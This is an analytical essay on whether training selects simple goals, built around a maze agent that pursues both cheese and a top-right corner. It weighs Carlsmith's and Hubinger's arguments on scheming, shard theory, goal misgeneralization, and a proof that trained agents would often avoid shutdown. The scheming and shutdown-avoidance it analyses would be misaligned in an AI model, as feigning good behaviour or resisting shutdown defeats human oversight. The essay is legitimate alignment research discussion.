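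Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for an AI system that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks. He gave simplicity arguments little independent weight in this estimate. The maze agent can't scheme, because it has no memory and no information about its training. It can only help test whether training produces a single, simplest goal.

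### What "simple" means

Carlsmith distinguishes two substantive senses of simplicity. Hubinger uses the first, re-writing simplicity, which depends on how long a program would be if it re-wrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. The shorter the program, the simpler the algorithm. The second, parameter simplicity, depends on how many of its parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm.

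How simple a goal is depends on the language used to describe it. "Go to the cheese" might take one line in a language with a built-in command for finding routes. Without that command, most of the program would be route-finding, and a rule that avoided long routes might be shorter. Computer scientists often set this problem aside because translating between two languages adds at most a fixed length to any program, but that length may be greater than the difference between the goals being compared.

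Parameter simplicity avoids this choice, and training might favour it because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work that earns reward. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to expect a bias towards simplicity. It probably applied only weakly to the maze agent, though, because the network had more capacity than it needed.

Carlsmith also warns against a trivial sense of "simpler" that just means "more likely to begin with". If we call a solution simple because training tends to find it, then training finds simple solutions by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

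A mathematical result called the Levin bound illustrates the danger. Let P(f) be the probability that randomly chosen parameters implement a function f, and K(f) the length of the shortest program that computes f. Then

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

where c doesn't depend on f. Each additional digit in the shortest program halves the upper limit on the function's probability. Carlsmith suspects that the result is nearly empty, because one can always construct short descriptions for whatever is probable. He is more impressed by experiments that measured complexity independently, by how far a standard method could compress a function's outputs, and found that simpler functions were indeed more probable.

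Both the bound and the experiments concern functions, but the argument depends on a bias towards simple goals. A network's function covers everything it does, including how it finds its way around walls, and the simplest function that earns full reward need not contain a simple goal. Carlsmith adds that a bias towards simple functions may help networks learn because patterns in the world tend to be simple. This explanation doesn't apply to goals, since there is no true goal for the network to discover.

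It is also hard to predict which goal will be simple for a network. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, it later preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young trained similar agents in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Nobody could have predicted both results by counting the words in "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line".

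### Goals unrelated to training

If training selected very strongly for simple goals, and the path it took made no difference, a schemer's goal might have nothing to do with its training. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system trained to collect gold coins. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal for a system with a detailed world model, the argument would predict that the system ends up with that goal, even if hydrogen played no part in its training.

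Carlsmith doubts this prediction and expects a goal closer to the training, such as a desire for gold in general. One could reply that goals become simpler for a network to adopt if training makes their objects prominent. But this would also apply to reward and the developers' intended goal, which are especially prominent in training.

The maze agent's two targets are both closely tied to its training, as Carlsmith would expect. This is only weak evidence for his view, because an agent that can't scheme has to pursue something connected with the cheese to find the cheese at all. Training could select hydrogen as a goal only in an agent that understood how reaching the cheese now would get it hydrogen later.

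### Four candidates for the maze agent

Testing the argument requires listing what the network might have learned and checking which candidates fit its training. The table lists four candidates for the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, with predictions for new mazes where the cheese lies outside that region and off the path to the corner.

| What the agent might have learned | Full reward in training? | Prediction for new mazes |
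|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese, wherever it is | Yes | The mouse always goes to the cheese |
| Go to the corner | No, it misses any cheese that isn't in the corner or on the way | The mouse always goes to the corner |
| Go to the top-right region, then look for the cheese | Yes, apart from a few extra steps | The mouse always heads for the region first, and may then turn back for the cheese |
| Follow several pulls whose strength depends on the situation | Yes, if the pull of the cheese wins inside the region | The mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and not in others, depending on the layout |

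With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, ten extra steps reduce the value of the cheese by only about 1 per cent.

In ordinary English, "go to the cheese" is the shortest description of a goal that earns full reward, so a straightforward reading of the argument predicts that the mouse will always go to the cheese. It didn't in about three out of ten mazes that forced a choice. The mouse also can't have wanted only to reach the corner, because then it would never have turned off for the cheese. Nor does it generally go to the region first, since the network usually prefers the step towards the cheese at the decision square.

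Only the mixture of pulls fits the results, but it is also the vaguest candidate, since it would have fitted just as well if the mouse had reached the cheese in 30 or 95 per cent of the mazes. The regression on distances is better evidence for it, because it showed that the layout of the maze helps to predict the mouse's choice. Shard theory makes more specific predictions about which situations should strengthen which pull.

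A single goal combined with a faulty world model could also explain the agent's behaviour. The agent may only ever want cheese but lose track of distant cheese and assume it is in the top right, where it was throughout training. Some of the network's late channels do behave as if they encoded this false location. But the cheese-tracking channels mark the cheese's true position halfway through the network, so the error would have to arise in later layers despite correct information in earlier ones. Behaviour alone can't settle whether the network has a second goal or a systematic error, just as fitting a utility function to the agent's choices wouldn't show how it makes them. However, an agent with this error would lack the competent world model that the argument depends on.

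### Turner's claim that the result refutes a common view

Turner went further and argued that the maze agent is evidence against a common description of training, in which training selects for policies that maximise reward and the network's other tendencies only break ties between policies that do equally well. If reward took strict priority, he reasoned, training with cheese in the 5 × 5 region should produce agents that always go to the cheese, since going to the corner often earns nothing. But the trained agent doesn't reliably go to either the cheese or the corner.

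Turner also objected to loosely describing the network's goal as "go to the top-right 5 × 5". Entering the region doesn't earn reward, so a fuller description has to include what the mouse does next. He thought that a precise answer would have to be that the network learned several goals, which become active in different situations and wouldn't all maximise reward on their own. In his view, this refutes extremely confident versions of the claim that reinforcement learning selects very strongly for goals that maximise training reward.

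To see how much this establishes, let R(π) be the average reward of a policy π in the training mazes and K(π) its complexity. The view Turner criticised can be written as

minimise K(π) among the policies with R(π) = R_max

where R_max is the highest possible reward. Only training mazes count towards R(π), and the cheese was always inside the region there. The network finds the cheese in nearly every training maze, so the mixed policy as a whole earns about as much reward as a policy of going to the cheese everywhere. A rule that put reward strictly first could have selected it.

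Turner's prediction that the agent should always go to the cheese follows only for mazes like those in training. Extending it to new mazes requires assuming that the agent pursues a single goal and keeps that goal in the new mazes. The experiment therefore counts against the combination of strict priority for reward and a single goal. It also refutes the idea that every goal inside an agent must be one that would have earned full reward by itself, since the pull towards the corner would not have done so and training evidently didn't remove it.

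Brown and Young make the same point about their own agents, which trained with one goal object at a time. Nothing in training determined what these agents would do with two unfamiliar objects. But their preferences between such objects were fairly consistent, so something systematic determines the behavior that reward leaves open, even if it doesn't always favor the simplest goal.

One reader doubted that anyone holds the view Turner attacked. If reward took strict priority, the reader pointed out, a network that memorised its training data would nearly always win. In the maze game, such a network would store the best move for every picture in its 100,000 training levels. No general rule for solving mazes could earn more reward in those levels, and any rule that occasionally failed would earn less. Trained networks do find their way through new mazes, so their bias against memorising must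 do more than break ties. A more realistic description would be a trade-off:

maximise R(π) − λ · K(π)

The number λ sets how much reward can be lost in exchange for a simpler policy. Turner limited his claim to extremely confident versions of the view. It is somewhat persuasive against those, but much less so against people who already thought in terms of a trade-off between reward and simplicity.

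### How strongly training presses for reward

Carlsmith's *On "slack" in training* uses "slack" for how much room training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. One can rule out an agent because it would earn slightly less than another only when there is little slack. But even having no slack wouldn't narrow the possibilities to one goal. In Carlsmith's example, an agent is rewarded for collecting gold coins in an environment where coins are the only gold objects. An agent whose goal is to collect anything made of gold would do equally well there. To separate the two goals, developers have to include situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour.

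The maze agent's failure seems to be mostly of this kind. Mini's retrained network soon earned the maximum reward, so it probably had little room to improve in mazes with the cheese in the region. Training put no pressure on how it handled cheese outside the region in larger mazes.

A related failure can occur even when training includes some situations that separate the goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training methods that maximise average reward. If those situations are rare, an agent with the wrong goal loses very little reward on average, so a method that only approximately reaches the maximum may leave that goal in place. The paper proves that misgeneralization remains possible under such approximate optimisation, but not under a method that minimises the worst expected regret. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns and the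 most it could have earned. In experiments in simple grid-worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. Such a method could help with the maze agent only if some of its levels had the cheese outside the region.

Turner and Hubinger disagreed more generally about whether one can infer what a network has learned from its good performance. They discussed this in terms of loss, the error score that training reduces, which is roughly the opposite of reward. Hubinger had written that scheming might be the easiest way for a model to work out how to do well in training. Turner objected to the assumption of a "need to do well in training". He wrote that people imagine two algorithms, decide by verbal reasoning which would achieve the lower loss, and conclude that training will favour that one. He thought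 that loss doesn't constrain training nearly that tightly.

Turner gave several reasons. Developers often stop training before loss is as low as it could be. In knowledge distillation, a network trained on a larger network's outputs can reach a substantially lower loss than a network of the same capacity fully trained in the ordinary way. So there are better parameter settings that ordinary training doesn't find. He also considered the available theory too imprecise to support confident predictions about which algorithm training will produce.

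Hubinger replied that he was not assuming that a model tries to do well in training, or thinks about training at all. An honest model need not. His claim was that training selects models by some combination of low loss and the network's own biases, in unknown proportions. Since the combined problem is difficult, one can hold one part fixed and study the other. For example, one can assume the level of performance expected of powerful future systems and ask which algorithm reaches it most easily. In the notation used above, this means

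minimise K(π) among the policies with R(π) ≥ r

where r is the required performance and K stands for whatever the network's biases disfavour, not necessarily complexity alone.

Turner at first called this somewhat more reasonable, though he said he had never heard anyone use it. On reflection, he denied that anyone knows that training selects by such a combination in the sense Hubinger's argument depends on. He asked what "training selects for low loss" predicts beyond training making many small changes that each locally reduce loss.

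The maze agent doesn't show whether Hubinger or Turner is right. It met any reasonable performance requirement in its training mazes, so treating performance as a constraint is harmless here. But a policy of always going to the cheese and a mixture of pulls both meet that requirement, so Hubinger's method can yield a prediction only if we know which is easier for the network to learn. Turner's doubts apply fully to any attempt to work that out in words.

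### Could the mixture be the simplest solution?

A defender of simplicity bias can accept the maze results and still argue that a mixture of local rules was the simplest policy for this network, even if it takes longer to describe in English. This objection is serious because the network's design makes some tasks harder than their descriptions suggest.

"Go to the cheese, wherever it is" requires finding a route to any open square, and the largest mazes have 337 of them. The training region contains at most 17 open squares, so in training the network only had to find routes to a small part of a large maze. A network that can reach the top right from anywhere, and find cheese once it is near, may need less machinery than one that can find a route between any two squares. Convolutions also pass information only a short distance at a time, which favours rules that respond to what is nearby.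 If the mixture does need less machinery, a bias towards parameter simplicity would favour it over the single goal.

But nobody has measured the complexity of the mixture or of a policy that always goes to the cheese. The retargeting experiments suggest that the network can find routes to many squares outside the training region, so it may already have most of what it needs to go to cheese anywhere. Without a measurement, calling the mixture simplest because training produced it only defines "simplest" as whatever training produces.

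One could test the idea by training two series of progressively smaller networks, one with cheese in the 5 × 5 region and one with cheese anywhere. If the mixture is simpler, the first series should still find the cheese in its training mazes at sizes where the second begins to fail. One could also remove parameters from trained networks and compare how many each policy can lose before it fails. Neither test would be perfect, since a network might fail because a good solution is hard to find rather than because it takes many parameters.

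Results from CoinRun suggest that networks do sometimes prefer simple generalisations. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of training levels was enough to make the agent mostly seek the coin. A commenter on a later essay about scheming pointed out that the agent could have learned any number of strange rules that fitted those few levels, all of them more complicated than going to the coin. The maze results are compatible with this, because the CoinRun agent trained on examples from the whole range of coin positions that researchers later tested, whereas the maze agent never saw cheese far from the top right during training.

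If the mixture did turn out to be the simplest policy, this would support the claim that training favours simplicity, but not the claim that it finds the simplest goal. The maze agent's complexity would then lie mostly in how it finds routes and weighs its goals against each other, and ranking possible goals by simplicity would not predict its behaviour.

### Whether there is a separate goal to select

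Hubinger's sum assumes that the goal is a separate part that training can exchange without changing the rest of the agent. Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, describes such an agent as having a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. In a messy agent, behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of heuristics and desires that become active in particular situations, so it is hard to separate the agent's goals from its beliefs or abilities. Carlsmith thinks of this as a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle. People can plan for almost any task they are given, but some of their desires may arise only in particular situations, such as wanting a biscuit when they walk past the jar.

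The kind of agent that training produces may depend on how varied the training is. Carlsmith expects explicit planning to be useful when an agent has to cope with many different environments, and local heuristics to be useful when it has to act quickly in a few. A bond trader with good instincts can outperform one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts might fail in another market. The maze agent trained on mazes of many sizes and layouts, but the cheese's location varied very little. One might therefore expect the agent to navigate flexibly but choose its target by habit.

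The editing experiments fit this description. Writing a positive number into channel 55 often sends the mouse through the corridors to a new place, much as changing the contents of a goal slot would redirect the engine. But in a clean agent, the new target would replace the old one everywhere. In the maze agent, the pull towards the corner remains and often outweighs the edit when the chosen square is far from the usual path.

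Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that a separate goal slot is unlikely. To work with any possible goal, an agent would have to keep information that is useless for its actual task, and it couldn't take shortcuts that the task allows. Training a whole network for one task usually produces better results than assembling it from reusable modules. On this view, an agent learns many heuristics that depend on the situation, and people later attribute a goal to it if that describes its behaviour compactly.

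They add that even a clearly separate inner goal might not explain what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, and a second program picks the plan that seems least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If N is very large, they expect the system to choose plans that exploit flaws in the second program, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect clever schemes to prevent lawsuits, even though avoiding lawsuits is the only objective written into the system.

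Belrose and Pope also reject simplicity arguments because the same reasoning could show that networks never generalise. A network that has memorised its training data could do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the same answer, so a preference for simplicity should favour memorising. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to an entirely different rule doesn't seem simple. In the maze agent, the pull of the cheese weakens gradually as the cheese gets farther from the corner, so this reply doesn't seem to count against the agent's mixture of goals.

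Carlsmith answered that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. A person who books a flight because they want to be in New York represents both that aim and how the booking serves it. Researchers are similarly divided about AI systems. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), some attribute goals wherever this helps to predict behaviour, while others look for corresponding internal states.

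Evidence from the maze agent partly supports both sides. Belrose and Pope are right that the agent doesn't appear to have a single slot whose contents decide where the mouse goes. But its cheese-tracking channels are more than a convenient description of behaviour, since researchers can locate them and redirect the mouse by changing them. Belrose and Pope propose predicting an agent's goals from the behaviour illustrated in training, and they acknowledge that they don't know which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. In training, nearly every successful run involved going both towards the top right and to the cheese, so their method would predict both tendencies but not which one would dominate in a particular maze.

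Carlsmith thinks that scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than many training tasks do. A schemer has to behave well because it calculates that this serves a later aim, and it must be ready to stop when the calculation changes. A system that performs well because of many local habits would also need planning that could override them. Carlsmith still thinks a system with messy goals could seek power, since humans have messy goals and often seek it.

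## Whether a single utility function could describe the agent

An agent without a separate place to store a goal might still behave as if it had one goal. A utility function assigns a score to each outcome, and an agent maximises it by always taking the action with the highest expected score. If a single utility function fitted the mouse's choices, one could say that the mouse wants a single thing, a particular balance between reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. Whether the mouse has one goal or several may therefore depend partly on how one describes it.

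### Fitting a function after the fact

Some utility function fits almost any behaviour. Let h be the history of an episode so far and a the next move, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would make move a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent then scores 1 at every step, and no other move would score higher. The maze agent draws its moves at random, so one would use its most probable move. Even a creature that only twitches maximises some utility function, an example from AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

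A function like this predicts nothing, because writing it down requires already knowing what the agent will do. Saying that an agent maximises a utility function is informative only if there are limits on what the function can depend on. For example, a function that depends only on where the mouse ends up can't describe a mouse that prefers the cheese to the corner, the corner to some third square, and that square to the cheese.

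### A random goal that fits the training

One way to limit the possible functions is to require that they fit the agent's training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the functions that do so the training-compatible goal set. Let θ be a function that assigns a reward to every state of the environment, and S_train the set of states the agent visited in training. Then

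G_T = {θ : in every state s in S_train, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward under θ}

In CoinRun, this set contains functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal drawn uniformly at random from the set.

They use this to study whether an agent would avoid being shut down in a new situation. If a goal in the set makes shutdown best, one can swap the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for another new state that the agent can visit repeatedly. The altered goal still fits the training, because neither state occurred there, but it makes staying on better, because the agent can collect the larger reward many times. If there are n such states, each goal that makes shutdown best corresponds to n goals that make avoiding it better. At least n/(n + 1) of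 the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, provided later rewards count for enough and the agent can't return to any state from its training.

Turner had helped to prove the general theorem behind this result, but he objected to this application of it in the comments on the forum version of the paper. He argued that the assumption of a random goal predicts the maze agent's behavior poorly. Training puts no limits on what a goal rewards in mazes where the cheese is outside the training region, so a goal in the set could reward the mouse there only for standing in the bottom-left square. Most goals in the set would lead the mouse neither to the cheese nor to the top right, so the assumption assigns almost no probability to what the mouse actually did.

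A rough calculation shows how little the assumption predicts about where the mouse will go. Suppose a goal gives each of the 97 open squares in a 13 × 13 maze an independent random value, and the mouse heads for the square with the highest value. The probability that this square is the cheese or the corner is 2/97, or about 2 per cent. The probability of that happening in ten mazes in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁷. The shutdown proof works because rewards outside training can be changed freely, but that freedom also makes the assumption useless for predicting the mouse's destination.

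Turner preferred the hypothesis that a network develops motivations related to obvious correlates of its past reward. Before he saw how the network generalised, he used this hypothesis to predict that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right 5 × 5 region and search for cheese more strongly once there. This was only partly right, because the mouse often turns towards cheese long before it reaches the region. His other prediction, that the mouse would sometimes pursue cheese and sometimes go to the region, held up well.

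Turner's comparison is convincing against the hypothesis that all goals are equally likely, but that hypothesis is easy to beat. The simplicity argument uses much the same set of goals but assigns more probability to short ones, so it would have given "go to the cheese" a far higher probability.

### Does a utility function have to be stored in the network?

Turner also doubted that the network contains a reward function that it maximises, and offered to bet on it. Another commenter replied that this didn't matter, because an agent can act consistently with a utility function even if no part of it computes one, just as an object obeys the conservation of momentum even if it is labelled with the wrong momentum. Turner had pointed out that the CoinRun agent's actions didn't match its own reward estimate. By the commenter's reasoning, this shows only that the estimate is the wrong function,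 and some other function might still fit the actions. The commenter asked what in the maze results ruled this out.

Turner answered that he had never denied that one could rationalise the mouse's behaviour afterwards. He was asking how strongly each hypothesis had predicted it. This seems right, and it answers much of the commenter's point, because a utility function is nearly guaranteed to exist, so its existence can't be evidence for the random-goal assumption.

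Victoria Krakovna agreed that the training-compatible set doesn't predict how a network generalises, at least when the new situations are entirely separate from training. She maintained that one can still use it to predict power-seeking, meaning gaining resources or avoiding shutdown because this helps with many different goals. She had also intended "goal" broadly, so that implicit representations such as the maze network's cheese circuits might count as well as explicit formulas for reward. Turner's "motivations" looked to her like training-compatible goals in this sense.

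By the end, Turner had acknowledged that he had confused two claims, and accepted that power-seeking follows from Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions. He still thought the assumptions unlikely to hold for real networks, while Krakovna regarded them as strong simplifications that future work could relax. Both expected that capable agents with goals would often seek power, but they still disagreed about whether the proof gives a reason to expect power-seeking from agents like the maze network, whose goals may not take the form of a reward function. Krakovna thought the proof could probably cover such agents, because it only requires that swapping rewards outside training leaves a goal in the set, but Turner disagreed.

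### One function for cheese and corner

The maze team tried to think of a utility function that would do better than a random one. In the simplest version, the cheese and the corner each have a fixed value, which the mouse discounts by the number of steps to reach it. This explains why a long walk makes cheese less attractive, but not the strongest effect in the regression, which is that cheese loses its attraction when it is far from the corner in a straight line.

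Grietzer therefore suggested a different function. The mouse receives some value on every turn, and more of it the closer it is to the top right. Sharing a square with the cheese adds a constant amount. The mouse discounts later value, and it doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. If x_t is the mouse's square at step t, f(x) the value of being close to the corner, and b the bonus for cheese, the mouse maximises

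Σ_t γ^t · [f(x_t) + b · (1 if x_t is the cheese square, otherwise 0)]

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose that the mouse expects to stay wherever it goes and to receive the bonus on every turn it spends with the cheese. If we ignore what it collects on the way, it should choose the cheese, S steps away, over the corner, K steps away, when

γ^S · [f(cheese) + b] > γ^K · f(corner)

Suppose the corner is worth 1 per turn and the bonus is 0.5. If the cheese is close to the corner, its square might be worth 0.7 without the bonus and 1.2 with it, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If the cheese is far from the corner, its square might be worth 0.3 without the bonus and 0.8 with it, so the mouse goes to the corner. The function therefore reproduces the corner effect. It also reproduces the effect of steps, since with γ = 0.99 the mouse goes to the corner even when the cheese square is worth 1.2,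 if the cheese is at least 19 steps farther away than the corner.

This account depends on the mouse not knowing that the episode ends at the cheese. If it knew, it would expect nothing from that square after the first turn, so the square's distance from the corner would matter much less. The function probably also has to discount the future more steeply than training did to match the observed effect of steps. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, the cheese in this example would have to be 183 steps farther away than the corner before the mouse gave up on it.

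The function doesn't reproduce the apparent effect of straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. Under the function, two pieces of cheese that are equally many steps from the mouse and equally close to the corner should be about equally attractive, even if one is much closer to the mouse in a straight line. Grietzer regarded such effects as the main reason to reject simple utility functions. But the evidence for this one is weak, and if it isn't real, the function accounts for the direction of every effect the team was confident about.

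A description based on a single utility function would also need some randomness. A strict maximiser switches abruptly from cheese to corner once the corner becomes slightly better, while the mouse's chance of reaching the cheese changes gradually. A rule that makes the probability of a choice rise smoothly with its advantage in value would fix this. In about 90 per cent of the pairs of objects that Brown and Young held back for testing, a rule of this kind, with one score per object, correctly predicted which object newer maze agents chose more often.

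Grietzer was somewhat sceptical that functions like this would fit the data, but thought they should be tested fairly. A fairly easy test would be to fit b, γ and the shape of f on 80 per cent of the mazes, then check whether the function predicts the rest as well as the regression does.

### Whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it prefers one plan for later but no longer prefers it when the time comes. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but the value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only a tenth. Adding up the two gives the following totals:

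| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice and again prefers to play first. They end up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that goals with different discount factors can't in general be combined into one consistent set of preferences that meets a few standard conditions for rational choice. If the discount factors are equal, adding the goals' rewards with fixed weights gives a single utility function. A mouse with separate goals for cheese and the corner could therefore behave exactly like a mouse with one goal. A single function would fail to describe the mouse only if the goals had different discount factors or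 their weights changed along the way.

Grietzer weakly suspected that the weights change with the mouse's position, so that its priorities shift within a single maze. The regression can't test this because it uses only one choice per maze. The team's maps of the mouse's preferred moves cover every open square, so they can be used to test it.

A mouse that heads for the corner from the decision square, but for the cheese when placed right beside it, may still be consistent, because the cheese is now a shorter walk. It would be stronger evidence of inconsistency if the mouse preferred to turn towards the cheese at the decision square and then, a few steps down that path, preferred to turn back. Each step brings it closer to the cheese and farther from the corner, so an agent with fixed values that discounts by steps should prefer more and more strongly to continue. On the maps, such a reversal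 would appear as two neighbouring squares whose arrows point at each other.

The best place to look for reversals would be winding paths that approach the cheese and then lead away from it before reaching it. If straight-line distance affects the pull of the cheese, this pull should weaken in the middle of such a path, and the mouse might turn around. The network has no memory, so its earlier choice couldn't keep the mouse on the path. The runs in which the mouse settles partway up the right-hand side are also worth checking, because it may be moving back and forth between two squares. Grietzer recommended the maps as evidence but didn't report a systematic count of reversals.

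Preference reversals within a maze would rule out utility functions that give the cheese and the corner fixed values in that maze. A utility function that scores whole histories could still describe the agent, because such functions can fit even inconsistent behavior.

### When several goals make a better description

Grietzer thought that even if the mouse was consistent, several goals might describe it more compactly than a single utility function. The function would have to base the values of the cheese and the corner on a strange mixture of distances. But those distances might make sense as measures of how closely a maze resembles the mazes in which each tendency earned reward.

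One way to measure a description's compactness is to count the binary digits needed to record what the mouse did. Recording the outcomes takes about 4,500 digits if we know only that the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the 5,239 mazes. With the regression formula, we need to record only where the formula was wrong, which takes about 3,500. The formula's four numbers therefore save about 1,000 digits, far more than it takes to write them down. But the regression is compatible with either one goal or several. Comparing a one-goal description with a several-goal description would require writing out each in full and adding the digits needed to record its errors.

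How well a single utility function describes an agent may depend on the agent. A reader of Grietzer's post expected a one-goal description to become simpler and more accurate as agents improved, and to be the better description by the time they reached human level, if not before. Turner disagreed and offered a bet. He thought even GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, was better described as having many context-dependent motivations. He added that an agent can choose actions by their expected consequences without pursuing the same objective in every situation. But if a mouse reached the cheese in 99 per cent of mazes, it would be hard to find a better description than that it wants the cheese.

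A many-goal description should also have to predict new behaviour. If the strength of each goal can depend on any feature of the maze, several goals can fit any behaviour after the fact, just as a utility function can. To test either description, researchers would have to fix its details on one set of mazes and then predict the mouse's choices in others, preferably including mazes where the two descriptions predict different choices.

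Behaviour alone may never settle whether the mouse has one utility function or two goals. Grietzer's function already contains one term for the cheese and another for the corner, so both descriptions could fit every move. Editing the network could help distinguish them. Retargeting often moves the pull of the cheese and leaves the pull towards the corner in place, which fits a description with separable parts. That case would be stronger if researchers could also weaken the pull towards the corner without affecting the mouse's response to cheese.

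## Shard theory and its predictions for the maze agent

Turner expected to find several goals in the maze network because of shard theory, which he and Quintin Pope set out in 2022. They developed it to explain how people acquire values, and they also apply it to AI systems. According to the theory, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Over time these computations become shards, which are parts of an agent's decision-making. Each shard favours one kind of outcome and is active mainly in situations like those where it led to reward. Turner has said that he began running experiments partly because he had not yet confirmed that real systems develop several such shards.

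### How reward produces a shard

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, illustrates the theory with friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Similar situations later bring up similar thoughts, which influence what the person does.

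The theory assumes that genes leave most of the human cortex without much useful structure at birth, that the brain learns to predict its next sensory inputs, and that rewards from simple inborn circuits reinforce some of its activity. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Pope compared this to the training of language models. These models first learn to predict text, and a smaller amount of reinforcement learning then directs what they have learned.

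Suppose a baby drinks some juice. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the computations that just led the baby to reach for the bottle. When the baby next sees a similar bottle, those computations become active again. As the baby learns more about the world, the computations come to depend on its concept of juice, so the baby now wants juice. Its plans needn't include the reward signal, so the value isn't a copy of the reward. Pope similarly says that GPT-4 doesn't normally aim to reduce its error in predicting text, even though its developers trained it to reduce that error.

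Shard theorists use "value" for any influence of this kind, including a passing urge to eat sweets. On AXRP, Pope said that values affect both which plans come to mind and how people rank those plans. For example, someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the plans that come to mind also depend on what is easy or familiar. Pope replied that people tend to reserve "values" for the parts of their planning that they and others endorse. The mouse can't endorse anything, so only shard theorists' broader definition could apply to it.

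One critic argued that the theory's assumption about genes is wrong because many human values are heritable. Turner answered that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, although genes are unlikely to encode it directly. They might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn. The dispute has little bearing on the maze network, which has no genes.

### How shards differ from goals and habits

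In an agent made of shards, the situation affects which outcomes the agent pursues as well as how it pursues them, whereas in an agent with one goal it affects only the best means of reaching that goal. For example, a baby may turn from an interesting adult to a bottle of juice and back again, without a fixed ranking of the two.

Unlike a habit, which ties a situation to an action, such as turning right at a certain fork, a shard favours an outcome, which may take different actions to reach from different places. In the full version of the theory, shards influence a shared planner, and reward strengthens the ways of influencing it that have worked before. The maze network's response to cheese is more like a shard than a habit in that it favours an outcome. When the team wrote a false cheese location into channel 55, the mouse often went there through corridors that the edit did not specify.

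Another critic thought shard theory merely restated a common view among machine learning researchers, that neural networks are just sets of heuristics. Turner had taken that view to mean that networks are collections of shallow statistical rules. He said shard theory is about heuristics that build on one another until they produce intelligence, and about the order in which they form.

The theory also allows an agent to become more unified as it learns. A shard that plans ahead can keep the agent out of situations that would activate competing shards. For example, a person who wants to be healthy may avoid the street with the sweet shop. The desire for sweets is then no longer rewarded and gradually loses influence. So evidence that an agent has several competing shards early in training doesn't show that it will keep them.

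### Turner's claims and the maze evidence

A reader of the March post saw no connection between its results and shard theory apart from the team's name. Turner replied with a list of claims he draws from the theory, and wrote that the team had looked for shards and that he thought they had found them. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

The best-supported claim is that agents have several goals, active in different situations. The regression on distances shows that how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse depends on the layout of the maze. In one maze that Mini and colleagues show, the mouse heads for the corner when it is only three squares north of the cheese. The evidence that the corner is a second goal is weaker. The October paper describes "multiple context-dependent goals", but Mini and colleagues identify circuits for only one of them, the pursuit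 of cheese.

Turner also claims that each goal consists of smaller parts, or subshards, which researchers can edit separately. The team weakened the mouse's response to cheese while strengthening its pull towards the corner, so these two influences are at least partly separable. As an example of subshards, Turner cites the different effects of editing channels 55 and 42. Grietzer's idea of separate gates is based on much the same evidence, which is too limited to settle whether each goal has separately editable parts.

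Another of Turner's claims is that it is more profitable to think of agents as having several goals than as optimising for a fixed objective. He says he would not have tried the project or its edits without shard theory. That is a good reason for a researcher to use the theory, but false theories can also suggest productive experiments. The mouse's choices don't settle the matter either, as a simple model shows. Suppose that each shard i has a strength ℓ_i(s) in situation s, and that the agent follows it with probability

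P(i | s) = e^(ℓ_i(s)) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j(s))

With only a cheese shard and a corner shard, this becomes

P(cheese | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = ℓ_cheese(s) − ℓ_corner(s)

This has the same form as the team's regression formula. In an average maze, z is 1.355, which could mean strengths of 1.355 and 0, or of 3 and 1.645. The regression therefore can't distinguish a weaker cheese shard from a stronger corner shard. It also can't distinguish shards from a single utility function, because the two strengths could be the values that one function assigns to the cheese and the corner. The evidence is consistent with the agent having no fixed objective, but it doesn't test that claim.

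Turner also claims that one can predict which goals will be active from the situations in which they earned reward. Grietzer applied this to the maze. During training, when a move clearly led towards the cheese and not just towards the corner, the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner. The cheese shard should therefore be more active when the cheese is close to either one. Grietzer also suspected that the network would generalise from each kind of closeness in several ways, so that both the number of steps and the straight-line distance would matter.

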